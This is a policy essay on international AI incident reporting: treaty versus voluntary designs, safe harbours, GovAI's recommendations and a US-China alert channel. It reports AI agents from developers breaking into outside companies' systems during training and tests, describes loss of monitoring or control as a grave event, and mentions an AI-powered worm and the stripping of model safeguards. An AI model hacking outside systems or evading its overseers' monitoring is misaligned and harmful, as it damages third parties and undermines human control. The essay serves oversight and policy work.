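A company has the least to lose by not reporting harm when it happens abroad. Victims at home can complain to a regulator or sue in a local court, but victims in another country may never learn whose model was responsible, and their government may have no power to inspect the company's records. Companies' promises to report can also favour the home government. In 2025, for example, Anthropic promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protections than the company's basic standard (Future of Life Institute, 2025, *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications*).

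The home government may also have little reason to share. Suppose the sending country loses 1 unit in staff time and embarrassment for each report it shares, and the recipient gains 5. Country A has most of the leading developers and learns of 40 incidents a year that matter to country B. B learns of 2 that matter to A. If both share everything, A loses 40 units and gains 10, while B loses 2 and gains 200. Together they are better off by 168 units, but A is worse off by 30, so it would have no selfish reason to keep a voluntary exchange going.

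A might refuse to sign a treaty because of these same numbers. B could offer A something in return, such as help with cybercrime investigations, or it could require companies that sell AI in B to report to B directly. The EU already requires this, but countries with small markets have less leverage.

A duty to report could also protect companies that are honest about their failures. Anthropic announced in July that its models had hacked into three companies during tests, and it disclosed a fourth case in September, according to The Star. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by mid-October. These disclosures give customers, critics and lawyers material about the two companies that they don't have about competitors who disclose nothing. If every developer had to report the same kinds of events, each report would probably do less damage to the company that filed it.

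A duty to report works only if developers search their records equally thoroughly. A developer that never searched would have nothing to report and might look safer than one that did. The rules therefore also need to require developers to search, which is harder to write into a rule and to check.

Supporters also argue that a duty would give officials clear legal authority to share. As described earlier, California's officials may lack the authority to send an incident report abroad. Opponents can reply that lawmakers could permit sharing without requiring it. But officials who are only permitted to share might still withhold reports, because they may be blamed if a shared report leaks, whereas nobody may ever find out about one they withheld. Under a duty, they would have to justify withholding it.

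### The case for voluntary sharing

Voluntary warnings can be faster than mandatory reports because an engineer can call a trusted counterpart abroad within the hour, whereas a company's lawyers will want to check any report the law requires. A treaty could reduce this delay by requiring only a short first notice that names the affected system and a contact person, and by protecting the sender from penalties for honest mistakes. It need not stop engineers from calling each other before the notice is sent.

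Countries may also be wiser to experiment before making rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) argued that voluntary reports would let the US government collect data and then set standards if it needed to. Wong makes a similar argument for an international pilot, which could reveal practical problems before countries consider a wider system. But a pilot might receive few reports, and nobody would know whether incidents were rare or companies were reluctant to report them. Its organisers could guard against this by checking from the start how many incidents known from other sources are also reported to it.

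Security is a stronger objection to a duty to share. A report may describe a weakness that nobody has fixed, or reveal an ability of a model that its developer's rivals didn't know about. But the recipient often needs little of this information. Services Australia, for example, could have fixed its portal without knowing how OpenAI's model worked. A treaty could let governments withhold sensitive details but still require them to disclose that an event had happened.

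Nobody could force a powerful country to obey such a treaty. Russia never reported the ruthenium release, and no international body could fine the United States or China for hiding an AI incident. A treaty could still have some effect where other countries were likely to discover the event anyway, and it could require each government to keep a contact point open. But if governments ignore a duty to report, other countries may wrongly take their silence to mean that nothing has happened.

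A broad duty could produce too many reports, as happened with the forwarding of bank reports in Europe. Limiting the duty to a short list of serious events would probably avoid this. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents are publicly known or alleged to have broken into outside systems in at least seven cases in 2026. Even if the true number were ten times as high, the companies' governments would have to send fewer than two notices a week.

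### Four designs

The options range from a pilot like Singapore's to a binding treaty. A treaty duty could cover a list such as this:

- an AI system gains access to computers in another country without permission
- someone steals the weights of a highly capable model
- a developer loses the ability to monitor or stop a model, outside a test designed to provoke this
- an AI system contributes to deaths or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure in another country

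The table compares four designs. The deadlines for the treaty are illustrative.

| | Voluntary pilot | Domestic duty, optional sharing | Treaty duty for grave events | Treaty duty plus a protected voluntary channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers, governments and users that choose to take part | Developers, to their own government | Developers, to their own government, which must tell others | The same, plus anyone who wants to report a near miss |
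| What is shared | Failures and near misses in agreed categories | Whatever the government decides to pass on | A short notice of each listed event, then updates | The same notices, plus near-miss reports without names |
| Deadline | None | Fixed for the developer, none for the government | 24 hours for the developer, then 24 hours for the government | The same for listed events, none for near misses |
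| Recipient | Participating countries | The home authority, then any country it chooses | Affected countries and a shared office | The same, plus an independent body for near misses |
| Protections | Confidentiality | Those in national law | Confidentiality, and no penalty for honest mistakes in a first notice | The same, plus protection from punishment for people who report near misses |
| Likely failure | The companies that know most stay out | Reports stop at the border | Important countries don't join, or interpret the list narrowly | Few people use the voluntary channel, or companies use it to avoid the duty |

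A pilot could start soonest because it needs no new law. California has roughly a domestic reporting duty with optional sharing. This arrangement helps other countries only if the reporting threshold is low enough to cover an incident and officials then decide to send the report abroad. The Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold, according to state officials.

The treaty's reporting duty would have made the biggest difference in the Medicare case. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. If the company and then the US government had each had 24 hours to report it, Australia would have heard by 14 August, 27 days earlier than it did. But the treaty would have had no effect unless the United States had joined.

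A voluntary channel could add reports that a mandatory one could miss. If OpenAI had not found the attack in its own records, a duty to report would have produced no report from OpenAI. But RubyGems knew in May that it was under attack, and it could have sent the details to an independent body, which could later have compared them with the wiki messages.

In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) argued for combining different kinds of reporting within the United States. Between countries, combining mandatory and voluntary reporting has the best chance of catching both grave events and early warnings, but it would need a rule that voluntary reports never count as meeting the duty to report. Otherwise, a company might describe a break-in as a near miss to gain legal protection and avoid the mandatory reporting deadline.

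Governments could begin with the pilot and use its categories when they negotiate a treaty, but they might also use the pilot as a reason to delay the treaty. Reporting duties can be delayed even within a single country. The United States has still not put into effect the cyberattack reporting duty that Congress approved in 2022.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, published *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* on 18 September 2026. The paper's proposals are meant for lawmakers in American states and the EU.

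| Recommendation | How it relates to the incidents of 2026 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | The breaches caused no known deaths or injuries, so harm-based rules mostly missed them | Defining a near miss without including every odd answer |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Most of the known breaches happened during training or testing | Developers provoke bad behaviour in tests on purpose |
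| Require independent investigations of serious cases | Outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach was voluntary and limited | Few investigators have the skills, and they need access to company secrets |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | Outsiders took 122 days to link RubyGems to OpenAI | People who run their own copy of a model can remove a label |
| Specify which data developers must keep | OpenAI found the Medicare breach in its old records | Storage costs and users' privacy |
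| Test safe harbours for early, candid reports | California sued OpenAI over a breach it had admitted | Protecting honesty without excusing negligence |
| Require plans to fix failures, and share the lessons | Agents from two developers broke into outside systems in the same summer | Detailed lessons can also help attackers |

The recommendations on identifying agents and keeping data may matter most to other countries. If agents carried a reliable identifier, a foreign victim could contact the developer directly, and the developer would find it harder to stay silent. An investigator could then use the retained data to check the developer's account.

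Independent investigation also matters because a developer's report may leave out embarrassing mistakes. GovAI points out that EU law doesn't require an outside investigation even after a developer reports a serious incident. An affected country could have the right to send representatives to the investigation, as in air accident inquiries, with limits on their access to the model's weights and other secrets.

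None of the seven recommendations would require a government to inform another government. They would improve the reports that a government could share, and lawmakers could adopt the recommendations without waiting for a treaty. A further rule could require developers to name the affected countries in each report, which SB 53 does not require.

### Safe harbours that work abroad

Evidence from aviation suggests that legal protection can encourage reporting, but the American railway programme shows that it may not be enough. For AI, the protection would also have to apply in more than one country. If California promised not to fine a developer that reported promptly, an Australian regulator could still use the report to penalise the developer. A developer with customers in 50 countries might then share its report with as few of those countries as possible.

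A treaty could solve part of this problem if each member agreed not to use a first notice as evidence against the company that sent it. Authorities could still investigate the event and punish negligence using evidence they gathered themselves. As in European aviation law, the protection should not stop victims from suing.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) recommends protecting developers from legal liability arising from their reports. It also suggests that developers could pay a deposit before joining a voluntary reporting scheme and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith. A deposit could be useful across borders, because a foreign authority holding it would not have to pursue the company for a fine.

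The deposit has two weaknesses. First, the incentive to be honest shrinks as the money is returned. If a developer deposits $100 million and gets back $20 million a year, hiding an incident puts the whole $100 million at risk in the first year but only $20 million in the fifth. Second, a developer that expects to have something to hide can decline to join, unless the law requires every company to pay a deposit.

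Safe harbours also do not help uncover incidents that a company chooses not to look for. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation of the wiki incident, calling the claim "false". Whatever happened in that case, a company that could be sued over what it finds has some reason not to search. Lawmakers could therefore limit the protection to companies that keep the required records and search them regularly.

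### Countries that distrust each other

The United States and China are unlikely to share everything on the list of grave events. If someone stole the weights of an American model, the US government would hardly want to tell China, especially if it suspected Chinese hackers. Experts see more room for cooperation on cybersecurity weaknesses and crisis communication (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

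The channel could be useful because countries share an interest in avoiding misunderstandings. Suppose an AI agent in an American test broke into the network of a Chinese power company. Chinese officials would see an attack coming from American servers and might assume the US government was behind it. If the United States quickly explained what had happened and which internet addresses to block, it would help China stop the attack and reduce the risk of Chinese retaliation.

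China might not believe the explanation, because a government could also claim that a deliberate attack was a test gone wrong. The message would be more convincing if it contained details that China could check, such as when the attack began, which machines it came from and when it would stop. The two governments could also practise using the channel with invented incidents, so officials would know whom to call and what to ask.

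For rivals, the most realistic list contains events that the sender benefits from disclosing. Bessent described the channel as a way to warn about incidents involving a country's own models, which fits this idea. However, a channel between two governments leaves out other countries. For now, if an American AI agent broke into systems in both China and Brazil, only China would have a channel for hearing about it. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told the Associated Press that the mechanism could set a precedent for other countries.

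### Models with no operator to report

Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. The developer of such an open-weight model usually has no record of how people use it. A law that requires developers to report incidents will therefore miss most incidents involving these models.

In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Their worm "adapts its strategy as it spreads from one device to the next". In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) consider this more worrying than the Hugging Face breach and argue that open models and AI agents urgently need independent incident reporting.

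If criminals released a worm like this, victims, security firms and cloud companies would probably be the first to know. They would see it as a cyberattack and might report it to a national cyber response team. The team's reporting form should therefore have a field for whether AI seems to have been involved and, if known, which model. The Paris signatories want alert systems to build on existing cybersecurity arrangements, which could help, and Singapore's pilot would accept reports from users.

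The original developer may still learn that people have found an easy way to remove a model's safeguards. The Paris signatories acknowledged the removal of safeguards, sometimes called abliteration, as a risk. A duty could require the developer to report this when it finds out. Other countries could then prepare for misuse, although nobody could recall the copies people had already downloaded.

Labels that identify AI agents would be of little use against criminals, who could remove them. Investigators may never learn who ran the model, so a useful report would focus on how the attack worked and how to stop it.

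### Countries without an AI regulator

A warning is useful only if someone in the receiving country can act on it. Canada, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates all signed the September Call, but Schwab and colleagues found no provision in any of the three countries for reporting serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI. A new AI regulator may take years to set up, but these countries could choose an existing office to receive foreign warnings much sooner.

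A national cyber response team is a natural choice to receive AI reports from other countries, because it may already have staff on call and know whom to contact at hospitals, banks and power companies. It would need instructions for warnings that don't involve a cyberattack, such as a report that a widely used medical chatbot has been giving dangerous advice. Neighbouring countries with few specialists could share an office to assess reports, while each keeps its own contact for urgent messages.

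The office should also be able to send reports. A hospital in a country without an AI law may be the first to notice that a foreign model is making dangerous mistakes, and it may not know how to reach the developer's government. A treaty or pilot could provide a common form and an address to send it to.

Small offices could easily receive more reports than they can read, which may already be happening at Estonia's financial intelligence unit. A shared international office could sort reports before forwarding them, perhaps using criteria like those Arcadia Impact tested, but urgent warnings should go directly to the affected country. Occasional unannounced test messages would show which contact points answer and how quickly.
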